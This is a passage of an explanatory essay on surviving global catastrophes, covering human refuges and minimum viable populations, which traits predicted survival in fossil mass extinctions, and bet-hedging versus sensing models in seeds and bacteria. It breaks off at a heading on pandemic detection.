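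Gas-fed bacteria need wells, pipelines, electricity and factories, so they would help if the sun dimmed but not if industry collapsed. Farming by hand could feed survivors of an industrial collapse, though far fewer people than modern farming does, and it would fail in a long winter. If a catastrophe stopped both, survivors would have only stored food and whatever refuges could grow. So even if resilient foods could feed people while industry works, that does not show that refuges are unnecessary.

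Ultraviolet radiation may be a danger after a nuclear winter ends. According to *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026), soot would suppress crops for the first several years after a nuclear war, and stronger ultraviolet radiation could also affect farming and livestock. Few studies have examined how this radiation would affect ecosystems in a nuclear winter. People leaving a refuge when the sky cleared might find the sunlight harmful, so they would need instruments to measure ultraviolet as well as temperature and radioactivity.

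### How many people are enough

Estimates of the minimum population vary widely. Genetic studies suggest that groups of about 70 people settled Polynesia and the Americas, and Hanson rounds this up to 100. Jebari's figure of 80 draws on one of the same studies, by the geneticist Jody Hey, so the two figures are not independent. Ecologists often use a "50/500 rule," which calls for at least 50 individuals to avoid harmful inbreeding and 500 to keep enough variation to adapt over the long term. Hanson also mentions an estimate that a sexual species needs at least 10,000 individuals. Turchin and Green settle on 100 to 1,000.

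The low figures come from groups that succeeded. Any that failed left no descendants for geneticists to study, and the first Americans had a continent full of game, which survivors of a catastrophe probably would not have. Turchin and Green note that the 50/500 rule counts only people able to have children, so a real community has to be larger. Inbreeding may be manageable, since they cite studies in which children of first cousins had 1.3 to 1.6 times the usual 3 percent rate of birth defects. Accidents are a bigger worry. If one killed 50 of the 150 people in a shelter, the group would be down to Hanson's minimum of 100.

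Frozen sperm, eggs or embryos could add genetic variety, but only while someone could keep them cold and use them. Hanson notes that if survivors were scattered and could not reach one another, humanity might need many thousands of them instead of 100. This is a fairly strong argument for refuges even when many people survive outside, since a refuge could give them somewhere to gather.

The number of survivors also affects how long recovery would take. Growing from 100 people to eight billion takes about 26 doublings. Early farming populations doubled about every thousand years. At that rate, recovery would take about 26,000 years, although Hanson expects a return to today's level within 20,000. If New Zealand's 4.7 million people were the only survivors, they would need about 11 doublings, and they would still have universities and factories. Turchin and Green think they could repopulate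 Earth in several centuries.

### Knowledge, seeds and fuel

What a refuge should store depends on how many people survive to use it. Jebari wants practical manuals, databases of science and culture, and equipment for restarting industry. Hanson doubts that any of this would help a hundred survivors. They could not support industry, and perhaps not even farming, so machines would break and most books would be useless to them. He would stock a refuge with people who already hunt, gather or farm by hand, and test whether groups leaving it could live that way. He cares much more that recovery happens than whether it takes one thousand years or a hundred thousand.

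These recommendations suit different situations, and planners can't know which they will face. Books take up little space, but skills disappear if nobody practices them, so a refuge would have to reserve some places for people who hunt or farm. Stored seeds also need skilled people. The Aleppo collection survived in Svalbard, but trained staff needed good land and years of work to regrow it. Several refuges with different mixes of people would be safer than copies of one best design.

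The habit of invention may be harder to recover than lost books. Beckstead cites the economic historian Joel Mokyr's view that advanced technology depended on a particular scientific culture in Europe and might never have appeared elsewhere. If so, civilization might not return even if isolated peoples survived. Turchin and Green fear that survivors on the continents would live by looting the ruins, because scavenging is easier than making things, until nobody remembered how to make them. Turchin and Green think a large island with schools and a working government could avoid this.

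Opinions differ most about fuel. People have already extracted most of the easily reached coal and oil, and Jebari thinks a new society could industrialize only if it had some other source of power. He would therefore supply refuges with solar panels, hydroponic equipment and machines for making parts on site. Hanson thinks depletion would probably matter little, because past growth rates have not depended much on natural resources. But that evidence comes from societies that could trade or switch to another fuel, and a small group might be able to do neither. Metals are less of a problem than fuel, because much of the metal people have mined remains in buildings and machines.

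Solar panels would solve this only temporarily, because they wear out after a few decades and 150 people could not build the factories to replace them. The panels could give the survivors time to set up simpler sources, such as water wheels, windmills and charcoal, and to decide where to settle. Spitsbergen, another of the islands that Turchin and Green consider, still has coal, but its airport and thousands of residents make it less isolated. No one has demonstrated that so small a group could fully rebuild industry, so this is the most speculative part of the case for refuges.

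### Whether refuges tempt leaders to take risks

A leader who expects to survive a war may be more willing to start one. Turchin and Green consider a more extreme case, in which someone causes a catastrophe to be its only survivor, or threatens to do so as blackmail. They think submarines carry less of this risk than bunkers, because anyone can dig a bunker but only large states or groups of states could obtain submarines. A state could still be reckless, however, and they accept that some dictators or billionaires might use submarines as personal refuges.

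The extra temptation is probably small, because many leaders already have somewhere to hide. Beckstead lists nine countries with bunkers for keeping a government running, and the US spent billions of dollars on its own bunkers during the Cold War. Jebari's shelter would house people chosen by lottery, not leaders. Anyone in power who tried to enter late might be carrying a disease, so the residents would have good reason to keep them out.

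A rival government might see a shelter as preparation for a first strike, particularly if its location were secret. Turchin and Green suggest making their refuge submarine conspicuous. It would be painted yellow, have a crew recruited from rival powers, perhaps sail under the UN flag, and broadcast a signal that it could switch off in an emergency. Hiding a refuge makes it harder for an attacker to find but may make war slightly more likely. Building some open refuges and some hidden ones would be one way to avoid relying entirely on either.

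## What survived the mass extinctions

No human refuge has been through a global catastrophe, but other species have been through several, and fossils show which groups survived. Natural selection can prepare animals for hazards that recur often, such as winters or droughts, but not for an asteroid that arrives once in a hundred million years. Animals that faced one were therefore in much the same position as the forester in Carlson and Doyle's model when sparks began to land in new places.

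Paleontologists distinguish mass extinctions from background extinction, the steady loss of species between them, which accounts for about 95 percent of all the species that have died out. *How predictable are mass extinction events?* (Foster, Allen and colleagues, 2023) describes a mass extinction as a distinct rise in extinction that hits more than one widespread major group within a geologically short time and reduces the diversity of life at least temporarily. The traditional list has five. The worst came at the end of the Permian period, 252 million years ago, and the latest at the end of the Cretaceous, 66 million years ago, when an asteroid struck and most dinosaurs died out.

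Selectivity is the extent to which a trait predicts which groups survive. If large snails die out less often than small ones, extinction is selective for size. Most of the evidence comes from sea animals with shells, because they leave good fossils. Paleontologists usually count genera instead of species. A genus is a group of closely related species, such as the one that includes lions and tigers, and it survives if any of its species does.

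### Traits that stopped helping

In *Mass extinctions and macroevolution*, Jablonski (2005) argued that mass extinctions kill more species and also change which traits affect survival. During the 140 million years before the end of the Cretaceous, genera of scallops and other shellfish that feed on the surface of the seabed did not last as long as genera of burrowers such as cockles. But in three mass extinctions, including the end-Cretaceous one, the two groups died out at about the same rate. Jablonski presented this as work in progress, partly because the two kinds of shell do not fossilize equally well.

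In normal times, genera of clams and snails with many widespread species typically lasted 130 million years, compared with 32 million for genera with a few local species. But at the end of the Cretaceous, neither the number of species in a genus nor the range of each species predicted which genera survived. Local abundance, diet, generation time and the way larvae developed didn't predict survival either.

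Genera with wide geographic ranges still survived more often. Jablonski (2008), in *Extinction and the Spatial Dynamics of Biodiversity*, sorted 289 genera of clams and their relatives by how many of the world's 16 marine provinces they lived in just before the asteroid struck. Of the genera found in only one or two provinces, 70 percent went extinct, compared with 20 percent of those found in eight or more. It apparently made no difference whether one species covered most of a genus's range or many species each occupied a small part of it.

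Survival in a mass extinction depends on features that have little to do with what natural selection has been improving, so the losses are neither random nor a harsher version of the usual competition. The paleontologist David Raup called this "nonconstructive selectivity." The rudists, a group of clams with heavy, cone-shaped shells and a unique hinge, vanished at the end of the Cretaceous. Jablonski thinks the hinge was probably not the cause. Rudist genera had narrow geographic ranges, as did other groups of clams that fared badly. In the orders whose genera typically lived in one or two provinces, a median of 93 percent of genera died out, compared with 32 percent in the orders whose genera were more widespread.

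Even so, one in five of the most widespread genera disappeared, and some very local ones survived. Jablonski concluded that other factors, or a good deal of luck, must also have played a part.

### How much a wide range helped

Payne and Finnegan (2007), in *The effect of geographic range on extinction risk*, tested the pattern with a worldwide database of seabed animals covering about 500 million years. Widespread genera survived significantly better for most of that time, even after allowing for their abundance and number of species. But range helped less in mass extinctions, and in several smaller crises, than the pattern in other periods would suggest. They attribute this to worldwide disturbances affecting animals with similar bodies and habits everywhere at once. This is a common-cause failure, in which distant populations share a weakness.

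A wide geographic range might protect a genus in at least three ways. Some of its populations may live outside the area that a disaster affects. According to the review *Selectivity of mass extinctions*, widespread animals may also tolerate a broader range of conditions, which would help them even in a global disaster. Heim and Peters (2011), in *Regional Environmental Breadth Predicts Geographic Range and Longevity in Fossil Marine Genera*, describe another common explanation, in which animals from far away recolonize places where a genus has died out. Of the three, only tolerance would still help if conditions became deadly everywhere.

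Monarrez, Heim and Payne (2023), in *Reduced strength and increased variability of extinction selectivity during mass extinctions*, revised the estimate using 6,562 genera from five classes of seabed animals over 485 million years. They measured a genus's range in each interval as the greatest distance between any two places where it left fossils. They also had to deal with missing fossils, since a genus can seem to have died out when nobody has found its later remains.

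Monarrez and colleagues used a method that ecologists developed for counting wild animals. Ecologists catch, mark and release some animals, then use the number that turn up in later catches to estimate how many living animals they missed. For fossils, each geological interval serves as a catch. A genus that appears in one interval, is missing from the next and then reappears must have been alive throughout, so such gaps show how often collectors miss a living genus.

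The method measures how strongly range affects the odds of extinction. A value of −1 would mean that a genus with a range one standard deviation wider than average had about 37 percent of the average genus's odds of dying out, and zero would mean that range made no difference. In normal times the value was clearly below zero in all five classes. During mass extinctions it moved toward zero in every class, and in three it was no longer significantly different from zero.

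| Class | Wide range in normal times | Wide range in mass extinctions | Body size in mass extinctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clams and relatives** | Helped | Helped less | No measurable effect |
| **Snails and relatives** | Helped | Helped less | Small genera at more risk |
| **Rhynchonellate brachiopods** | Helped | Not significant | No measurable effect |
| **Strophomenate brachiopods** | Helped | Not significant | No measurable effect |
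| **Trilobites** | Helped | Not significant | Large genera at more risk |

Brachiopods have two shells and resemble clams but are not closely related to them. Trilobites were armored sea animals with jointed legs, and the last of them died out at the end of the Permian.

Range may have had an effect even though the result was not significant. The comparison has 81 background intervals but only five mass extinctions, so the estimates for mass extinctions are much less certain. For both classes of brachiopods, the best-fitting model had no separate rule for mass extinctions, which is a reason to be cautious about the size of the change. Jablonski also suggested in 2008 that extinction risk rises for every genus in a mass extinction while the gap between widespread and local genera narrows, and he warned that sparse data could easily miss the smaller gap.

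Together, these studies suggest that dispersal gives good protection against regional disasters and weaker, less reliable protection against global ones. This is a problem for planners, because nearly all their experience is with regional disasters. A company that has kept running through fires and strikes because its offices are in several countries may overestimate how much that would help in a nuclear winter.

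### Ways of living that outlasted the animals

Clams and their relatives lost about 74 percent of their genera at the end of the Permian and about 64 percent at the end of the Cretaceous, yet some genera survived in almost every ecological group. Paleontologists define these groups by whether the animal can move, how it attaches itself, where it lives relative to the seabed and what it eats. For example, some clams burrow and draw water down through a tube, while others cement themselves to rocks or bore into them.

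Some of this would be expected from numbers alone. If each genus has a 74 percent chance of dying out, independently of the others, then a way of living with only one genus has the same chance of vanishing. The chance falls to 55 percent with two genera and about 5 percent with ten. But some ways of living had few genera, so random extinction at the observed rates should have eliminated more ways of living than actually disappeared. The losses must have fallen mainly on the ways of living that had the most genera.

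Nobody is sure why. Perhaps the genera in small groups happened to be widespread, lived in places that suffered less, or had bodies that coped better. Some evidence suggests that genera survived because they were widespread, and that their ways of living survived with them. It may also be that when food becomes scarce, the many specialists in a crowded group die out first, leaving the few generalists.

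Caribbean clams, snails and their relatives show a similar pattern without a mass extinction. *Selective extinction against redundant species buffers functional diversity* used 34,011 fossil records of 4,422 species from the past 23 million years. During the last 3 million years, 49 percent of the species died out, but the range of ecological roles shrank by only 3 percent. Species that shared a role with many others were more likely to disappear, particularly if they were small. This may be because they competed with one another as the environment changed.

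A role is also more likely to survive if the animals that perform it are not close relatives, because close relatives are more likely to die from the same cause. If a disease or a change in seawater kills one family of clams that filter food from the water, clams from another family may be able to keep doing it, since their bodies differ in other ways. Many of these ways of living evolved separately in unrelated animals, which may be part of the reason that roles survive.

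Ecological roles do not always survive a mass extinction. At the end of the Triassic, about 200 million years ago, land ecosystems may have lost as many as 17 roles, although new or surviving groups evolved to fill most of them soon afterward in geological terms. After the end-Cretaceous extinction, drifting single-celled organisms that kept algae inside them for food did not reappear for about 4 million years. A human society that lost the ability to make fertilizer could not wait that long, so replacements for lost functions need to exist beforehand.

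### What carries over to people

Selection among lineages can leave life as a whole with a larger share of widespread genera, because local ones die out more often, but it does not protect any particular lineage. Bet-hedging within a population is different, because some members of a single lineage are prepared for bad conditions while others grow in good ones. Raup (1994), in *The role of extinction in evolution*, observed that nearly as many species have died out as have ever appeared, and that those alive today are the trivial surplus. Life's record of survival is therefore little comfort to people who want humanity to survive.

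Humanity is also a single species, the only one left in its genus. A genus of clams can lose nine of its ten species and survive through the tenth. The survival figures for widespread genera therefore reflect many chances to survive, whereas humanity has only one. The figures do suggest that being widespread helps, but people already live on every continent and gained most of that advantage long ago.

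Human settlements are also connected by air travel, unlike clam populations on opposite sides of an ocean. The fossil evidence mostly concerns habitat hazards such as cooling, warming and loss of oxygen. It is much less relevant to a disease that travels with people, and almost irrelevant to an enemy that searches for them.

Another problem is that paleontologists study survivors after the fact, and with enough traits to examine, they are likely to find one that separates the survivors from the victims of any single event. A better test is whether the patterns found in one extinction help predict the victims of another. Foster and colleagues tried this with the extinctions at the end of the Permian, Triassic and Cretaceous. They described each genus by its range, its number of species and seven ecological traits, such as how it fed and what its skeleton was made of. They then trained a machine-learning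 model on 80 percent of the genera from one extinction and used it to predict the victims of another.

The models predicted poorly. Range and number of species were the best predictors in most of the intervals Foster and colleagues examined, but neither had much influence in these three mass extinctions. This seems to conflict with Jablonski's finding for clams at the end of the Cretaceous. The data may explain part of the difference. Foster and colleagues included many kinds of animals and measured range by counting the tectonic plates on which each genus lived, while Jablonski looked only at clams and their relatives and counted provinces. Foster and colleagues attribute the poor predictions to changes in sea life and in the Earth itself between events. A lineage can also lose traits it no longer uses, so surviving one catastrophe may not prepare its descendants for the next.

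Foster and colleagues' result makes it harder to learn from past survivors, because knowing in detail which animals survived the end of the Permian would have been little help in predicting which would survive the end of the Cretaceous. However, Monarrez and colleagues note that in earlier research the benefit of a wide geographic range sometimes disappeared during mass extinctions but did not reverse, whereas large bodies sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. A planner who knows nothing about the next shock might reasonably prefer a measure that is sometimes useless to one that may do harm, if it does not cost too much.

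Paleontologists have found little evidence that any particular region sheltered sea life at the end of the Cretaceous, so there may have been no single best place to survive, even in hindsight. That favors building several refuges for people in different climates over one in the most promising spot. The people in them would need the means to travel back, since recolonization may be part of why wide ranges help species survive.

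It is harder to say how many people humanity needs to be safe. Jebari treats a large population as a safety factor, which works if a catastrophe kills a fixed share of people. But local abundance did not help genera survive the end-Cretaceous extinction. Eight billion people who depend on the same few crops may be less safe than they seem.

Duplicated functions are probably the most useful lesson, because people often care that a function is performed and not who performs it. City residents need clean water, and it matters little to them whether it comes from a treatment plant, a sand filter or a pot on a stove. Three treatment plants that buy chlorine from the same factory are more like three clams of one family, because they could all fail together. A city with a mix of methods could lose most of its equipment and still have water, much as the seabed lost most of its genera and still had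 animals that burrowed, bored and strained food from the water.

The comparison also shows that the functions to duplicate first are those that only one facility can perform. The Caribbean species that died out most often shared their roles with many others, so the damage to the ecosystem was small. The damage to a city could be much greater if it lost the only laboratory that can test its water for an unfamiliar poison. A second such laboratory would add more safety than a fourth treatment plant, though it might go unused in a normal year.

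## Sensing versus bet-hedging in living populations

Many plants and microbes maintain a safeguard every year that helps only in a rare one. This strategy, called bet-hedging, lowers their average success but makes it vary less, so that no single bad period is fatal. Organisms can also sense a change in conditions and respond to it. The choice between bet-hedging and sensing resembles the one between resilience and prediction, and biologists have worked out fairly exactly when each does better.

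### Why one terrible year outweighs many good ones

A population that grows tenfold one year and shrinks to a tenth the next is back where it started, although the ordinary average of its growth factors, 10 and 0.1, is about 5. Because growth multiplies, the right average is the geometric mean, which for n years is the nth root of the product of the yearly growth factors. For these two years it is the square root of 10 × 0.1, which is 1. A single year with a growth factor of zero makes the geometric mean zero, however good the other years were.

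The biologist Dan Cohen built a model of this problem for annual plants in *Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment* (1966). Each seed either germinates, and yields a number of new seeds that depends on the year, or stays dormant in the soil. Suppose that 8 years in 10 are good and return 10 seeds for each one that germinates, while bad years return none. Suppose also that every dormant seed survives. If a fraction G of the seeds germinates, the population multiplies by 1 + 9G in a good year and by 1 − G in a bad one. Over many years, its average yearly growth factor is

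(1 + 9G)^0.8 × (1 − G)^0.2

To find the best G, we take the logarithm and set its slope to zero. This gives 7.2/(1 + 9G) = 0.2/(1 − G), so G = 7/9, or about 78 percent.

| Seeds that germinate | Good year | Bad year | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Half | 5.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 3.4 |
| 7/9 | 8 | 0.22 | 6.4 | 3.9 |
| 99 percent | 9.91 | 0.01 | 7.9 | 2.5 |
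| All | 10 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

Germinating every seed gives the highest arithmetic mean, but the population then lasts 20 years only if all 20 are good. The chance of that is 0.8²⁰, or about 1 percent. The expected number of seeds is still enormous, because each original seed would have 10²⁰ descendants in that 1 percent of cases. Lewontin and Cohen (1969), in *On Population Growth in a Randomly Varying Environment*, showed more generally that a population's expected size can grow without limit while its chance of extinction approaches 100 percent.

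Holding seeds back helps only if bad years are very bad. In this example, a bad year must return less than about 0.22 seeds for each one that germinates. If it returned half a seed, the best choice would be to germinate them all.

Bet-hedging also helps only if a bad year strikes all the seeds together. If each seed had its own separate 20 percent chance of failing, perhaps because a snail ate the seedling, about 80 percent of a large population would succeed every year. The population would multiply by about 8 each year with little variation, so germinating every seed would be best. *Phenotypic diversity as an adaptation to environmental uncertainty* (2008) makes this distinction in general terms. Selection favors a high arithmetic mean of yearly growth when risks differ between individuals, and a high geometric mean when the whole population shares them. A nuclear winter is a shared risk,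 so its losses can't be averaged across people the way an insurer averages losses from house fires.

### What a forecast adds

Cohen's *Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment when a correlation may exist* extended the model to organisms that receive some signal about the coming year, such as early rain. The best fraction of seeds to germinate then depends on the signal.

If the signal is right 90 percent of the time in both good and bad years, the chance of a good year after a good signal rises to about 97 percent, and the best fraction to germinate is also about 97 percent. After a bad signal, the chance is about 31 percent and the best fraction is about 23 percent. The population then multiplies by about 5.0 a year on average, compared with 3.9 without the signal.

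Even with a reliable forecast, a plant does best in the long run by keeping 3 percent of its seeds in the ground. If all its seeds germinated after every good signal, it would do much worse, because each year it would have a 2 percent chance of meeting a bad year after a good signal and losing everything. Over 20 years, the chance of this happening is about 33 percent.

*Stochastic and information-thermodynamic structures of population dynamics in a fluctuating environment* (Kobayashi and Sughiyama, 2017) gives an upper limit on how much a signal can increase population growth. The limit is the mutual information between the signal and the environment, meaning how much the signal reduces uncertainty about conditions. Kobayashi and Sughiyama note that the actual gain can be smaller. In the seed example, a perfect forecast would remove all the uncertainty about the year, about 0.50 in natural-logarithm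 units, so it could multiply the growth factor by at most e^0.50, or about 1.65. The forecast actually raises the growth factor from 3.9 to 6.3, or about 1.61 times.

### When a sensor is worth its cost

So far this section has assumed that sensing uses no resources. In 2005, the biophysicists Edo Kussell and Stanislas Leibler compared a population that uses resources for sensing with one whose cells switch types at random. In their model, the environment changes from time to time, and each environment has one type of cell that grows fastest in it. All the cells have the same genes, so a cell can change from one type to another.

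In the sensing population, every cell has machinery that detects a change in the environment, and the cells then switch to the type suited to the new conditions. The machinery slows their growth even when nothing changes. In the bet-hedging population, cells switch type at random, regardless of the environment, so a few cells of each type are always present. When the environment changes, the few suited to the new conditions multiply until they dominate.

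Random switching works best when the switching rates match the statistics of the environment. The ideal rate of switching from type j to type i is the probability that environment i follows environment j, divided by the average time that environment j lasts. If wet periods last 100 hours on average and a dry period follows three times out of four, the best rate of switching from the wet type to the dry type is 0.75/100, or 0.0075 per hour. Natural selection can adjust the rates without any cell measuring these statistics, because populations with better-matched rates outgrow the others.

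Sensing is the better strategy when its cost c is below

(1/τ) × [1 + ln(Δτ/2) − ln(1 + Δ/H) + I]

The symbols mean the following:

- c is the reduction in growth rate caused by the sensing machinery.
- τ is the average time that an environment lasts, which this version of the formula takes to be the same for all of them.
- Δ is the growth rate of the best-suited type minus the growth rate of the other types.
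- H is the rate at which cells in the sensing population switch to the right type after a change.
- I is the uncertainty about which environment comes next. To calculate it, let p_j be the share of environments that are of kind j and b_ij the probability that i follows j. Then I is minus the sum of p_j × b_ij × ln b_ij over all pairs. It is zero if the order is fixed, and ln n if n environments are equally likely to come next.
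- ln is the natural logarithm.

The formula comes from comparing how much each population loses per environment, relative to a population that always had the right type. Losses are measured in natural logarithms, so a loss of 1 leaves a population at 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the size it could have reached.

The sensing population loses cτ by carrying its machinery and ln(1 + Δ/H) while its cells switch. The random switchers lose 1 because some cells keep changing to types that don't suit the current environment, and ln(Δτ/2) + I while the few well-suited cells grow to dominate after a change. Sensing is the better strategy when its total loss is smaller, and solving that inequality for c gives its limit.

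Suppose that Δ and H are both 1 per hour. The limits on c are then as follows.

| Average duration (τ) | Next environment | Highest cost at which sensing pays, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | Always known (I = 0) | 0.042 |
| 100 hours | Ten equally likely (I = ln 10) | 0.065 |
| 10,000 hours | Always known (I = 0) | 0.0009 |
| 10,000 hours | Ten equally likely (I = ln 10) | 0.0011 |

A sensor is more valuable when it is less certain which change comes next, because random switchers have to spread their cells over more types. It is less valuable when changes are rarer, because sensing slows growth every hour, while the random switchers' loss at each change grows only with the logarithm of the time between changes. A sensor that reduces the growth rate by 0.01 per hour is worth having if the environment changes more often than about every 600 hours. With ten equally likely next environments,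 this threshold rises to about 870 hours.

The results assume a large population and environments that last long enough for it to adjust. When conditions change very fast, it may be best for cells to stay one type permanently. The results also assume that the sensor can detect every environment in the model, an assumption that surveillance systems for human societies cannot meet either.

### An environment with no weight

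A population's switching rates act as weights on the environments that might come next, and the population grows more slowly when those weights are wrong. If the rates suit transition probabilities b′_ij but the true ones are b_ij, the average extra loss of growth per environmental change is the sum of p_j × b_ij × ln(b_ij/b′_ij), plus a further term if the rates also imply the wrong durations.

Suppose 1 percent of changes lead to a particular environment, but the population's switching rates would suit one that arose only once in 10,000 changes. This mismatch adds 0.01 × ln 100, or about 0.046, to the average loss per change. The population gets back about 0.010 because its rates slightly favor the environments that follow the other 99 percent of changes. The net loss averages only about 0.036 per change, but the damage all comes in the 1 percent of cases when the neglected environment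 arrives. The recovered population descends from the few cells that already suited the new conditions, so a tenfold cut in their number leaves it about ten times smaller.

As the weight given to an environment approaches zero, the penalty for encountering it grows without limit. With no weight, there are no well-suited cells from which to recover. If the other cells can still grow slowly, the population falls further behind for as long as the environment lasts. If they die, the population goes extinct, as happens when a plant germinates all its seeds and then meets a bad year.

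Bet-hedging therefore protects only against conditions that past selection has included. A line of plants that keeps 1 percent of its seeds dormant grows by a factor of 9.91 in a good year, while one that keeps none grows by 10. The difference is under 1 percent, but if the two lines start out equal and the next 1,000 years are all good, the line with dormant seeds ends up about 8,000 times smaller. Unless bad years come often enough to remove its competitors, a line that hedges is likely to disappear before hedging helps it.

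de Groot, Tjalma and colleagues (2023), in *Effective bet-hedging through growth rate dependent stability*, give a reason to think this limit is not absolute. They point out that *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, can adjust to growing in water made entirely with heavy hydrogen, which it has almost certainly never met in the wild. Sensors can't fully explain such feats, because cells have sensors only for the conditions that evolution equipped them to detect.

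De Groot and colleagues start from experiments in which gene activity fluctuated more in slow-growing cells than in fast-growing ones. If poorly suited cells therefore change type more often, a population can try new types quickly when conditions are bad and switch less once some cells grow well. They extended Kussell and Leibler's model to include this effect. In a simple example with three environments, they let cells of the wrong type switch ten times as often as cells of the right type. The population adapted sooner after a change of environment and still reached the same growth rate afterward.

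This is a model of how cells might cope with conditions new to them, so it does not show that the mechanism accounts for growth in heavy water. In the simple example, badly suited cells stop growing but do not die, so they have time to keep searching. A poison that killed them in minutes would leave no time. The search would also fail if none of the states a cell can reach suited the new conditions.

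### Bacteria that survive antibiotics

The best-known example of bet-hedging in microbes is bacterial persistence, in which a few cells, called persisters, survive an antibiotic that kills their genetically identical neighbors. The populations that regrow from these cells are just as vulnerable to the drug, so the survivors are not resistant mutants. According to the review *Environmental fluctuations and their effects on microbial communities, populations and individuals*, persisters make up about 0.0001 percent of a fast-growing *E. coli* population.

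In *Bacterial persistence as a phenotypic switch* (2004), Balaban, Merrin and colleagues watched single *E. coli* cells in tiny channels and linked persistence to differences that existed before the cells were exposed to the drug. Cells switched between normal growth and a slow-growing state, and the slow growers could survive. This fits the model's prediction for rare environmental changes. Kussell and Leibler thought that *E. coli* might rarely encounter antibiotics in nature, in which case a permanent sensor would not be worth maintaining, though they noted that direct evidence was scarce.

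Later experiments have complicated this account. Umetani, Fujisawa and colleagues (2025), in *Observation of persister cell histories reveals diverse modes of survival in antibiotic persistence*, recorded how more than a million *E. coli* cells responded to antibiotics. In one ordinary strain taken from a fast-growing culture, 6 of about 380,000 cells survived ampicillin and multiplied again. Before treatment, all six had been growing about as fast as the cells that died. Some stopped growing in response to the drug, while others kept growing and dividing in distorted shapes.

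The result was different for cells from a culture that had long since stopped growing. Among about 100,000 of these cells, Umetani and colleagues found 187 persisters, and every one whose history they could identify had been dormant. With another antibiotic, ciprofloxacin, all the persisters with known histories had been growing, even in samples from cultures that had stopped growing.

*A link between aging and persistence* also casts doubt on whether the switching is random. The study found no cells switching to dormancy once *E. coli* had reached steady growth, and ampicillin then killed the entire population. When the drug was given an hour after the cells were loaded, about 1.2 percent survived, probably because they were still dormant from an earlier period of starvation. But Umetani and colleagues found a few non-growing persisters in a modified strain after diluting away the cells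 left over from earlier starvation. The results may differ partly because such cells are rare, and an experiment needs a great many cells to catch one in 100,000.

Persistence therefore seems to be several defenses, only some of which are strictly bet-hedging. When starvation triggers dormancy, the cells are responding to a signal, even if dormancy happens to protect them against an unrelated drug. This kind of dormancy resembles people's general-purpose defenses, such as stored food.

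### Watching bet-hedging evolve

The persistence experiments show how cells survive, but not how bet-hedging evolved. Hubertus Beaumont and colleagues investigated its evolution in a 2009 experiment. *The evolutionary emergence of stochastic phenotype switching in bacteria* (Rainey, Beaumont and colleagues, 2011) describes that experiment in detail.

In one experiment, researchers grew 12 lines of the soil bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, moving each between still and shaken broth every three days. At each move, they grew colonies from the cells on a plate and started the next round from a single colony whose type differed from the one that had founded the current round. Each line therefore had to produce a new type every round. The selection rule imitated an immune system that learns to recognize whichever type is common.

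After eight rounds, 2 of the 12 lines had evolved cells that switched at random between two forms, one with a thick capsule around the cell and one mostly without. Researchers traced one of these lines through nine mutations. The ninth alone caused the switching when they put it into the original ancestor. But it spread only because earlier mutations had left its immediate parent less fit than that ancestor.

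Computer simulations by Eric Libby and Paul Rainey suggest that switching can spread under such a regime even when it starts out rare and slows growth. They also found that the new forms need not be well suited to the environment, because simply being different helps cells avoid recognition. This hazard belongs to the agency class, in which an opponent seeks out its victims. Against cold or hunger, by contrast, a new form helps only if it copes with the conditions.

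Barnett, Meister and Rainey went further with the same species in *Experimental evolution of evolvability* (2025). They required four groups of eight lineages to evolve back and forth between a form that makes cellulose and grows as a mat on the surface of the broth, and a form that does not. A lineage that failed to produce the required form in time died out, and a copy of a surviving lineage replaced it.

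In one group, a lineage evolved a genetic switch when a gene gained extra copies of a seven-letter stretch of DNA. Cells often add or drop such copies by mistake when they duplicate their DNA, and these errors turned the gene off or on. The local mutation rate rose about 10,000-fold, and the share of lineages dying at each change fell from 26 to 10 percent. Two other groups evolved higher mutation rates across the whole genome, and the fourth died out.

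The switch gave the cells apparent foresight only about the two conditions they had met repeatedly. Barnett and colleagues say that such adaptation depends on future challenges resembling past ones, though they suggest that a microbe with many switches might produce combinations useful in new situations. They acknowledge that their strict regime was contrived and that such stringent conditions are probably limited in nature, although microbes under immune attack may face something similar.

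### Where the comparison with a civilization fails

The evolved switch also depended on copies of successful lineages replacing lost ones. Without these replacements, all four groups would have died out early. Humanity is a single species and has no such replacements.

Hedging with lives, as seeds do, would be intolerable for people even when it succeeds. The best strategy for Cohen's seeds loses 78 percent of them in every bad year, and about one year in five is bad. The strategy is good for the population because each seed matters only for the descendants it might leave. A government cannot treat citizens that way, so it has to hedge with supplies, sites and skills, and it can ask only a few people to live in a refuge.

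People also recover far more slowly than bacteria. One survivor dividing as fast as the cells in the ampicillin experiment could have a billion descendants in about 13 hours. Humans starting from 100 survivors might need thousands of years to reach today's numbers, and another disaster could wipe them out in the meantime. The bacterial model counts a long recovery from a few survivors as lost growth, but it omits the risk of extinction during that recovery because it assumes the population is always large.

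Sensing is also more practical for people than for bacteria because people can share what they detect. Every bacterium in Kussell and Leibler's sensing population has to carry its own machinery, so the resources spent on sensing rise with the number of cells. A few telescopes can find asteroids on behalf of eight billion people, and another billion people would not require more telescopes. The finding that sensing isn't worthwhile for rare changes is therefore weaker for a civilization than for bacteria.

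People can also take into account conditions that no ancestor has met, which a population of cells can do only by chance. When scientists described nuclear winter, no society had lived through one, so selection could not have prepared anyone for it. People cannot plan for a hazard that nobody has imagined, but they can avoid committing everything to the conditions they expect. In Cohen's example, holding back 1 percent of the seeds reduces growth in a good year by less than 1 percent. In a bad year, the population loses 99 percent of its seeds instead of all of them, which is still a catastrophe but leaves some to grow.

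## Detecting unnamed threats and responding fast

Dormant seeds protect a plant without any information about the coming year, while seeds that germinate after early rain rely on one signal. People can also use threat-agnostic measures, which fall between these two. Such measures detect harm in general, or counter it with tools that work whatever the cause, so no one has to know beforehand which threat is coming.

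Power grids have for decades used a measure that shows a loss of supply whatever its cause. All the generators on a grid turn in step, which gives the current a steady frequency of 50 cycles a second in Europe and 60 in North America. If a large power station fails, the remaining generators have to carry its load and they slow down, so the frequency falls. It falls in the same way whether lightning, a fire or a software fault shut down the station. Automatic switches measure the frequency and disconnect some customers when it drops too far, which brings demand back in line with supply. Engineers can look for the cause afterwards.

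The switches work because many faults share one measurable effect, and disconnecting customers corrects it within seconds. Public health agencies are trying to build a similar defense against pandemics, where the effects are harder to measure and responses are much slower.

### A test for the wrong Ebola

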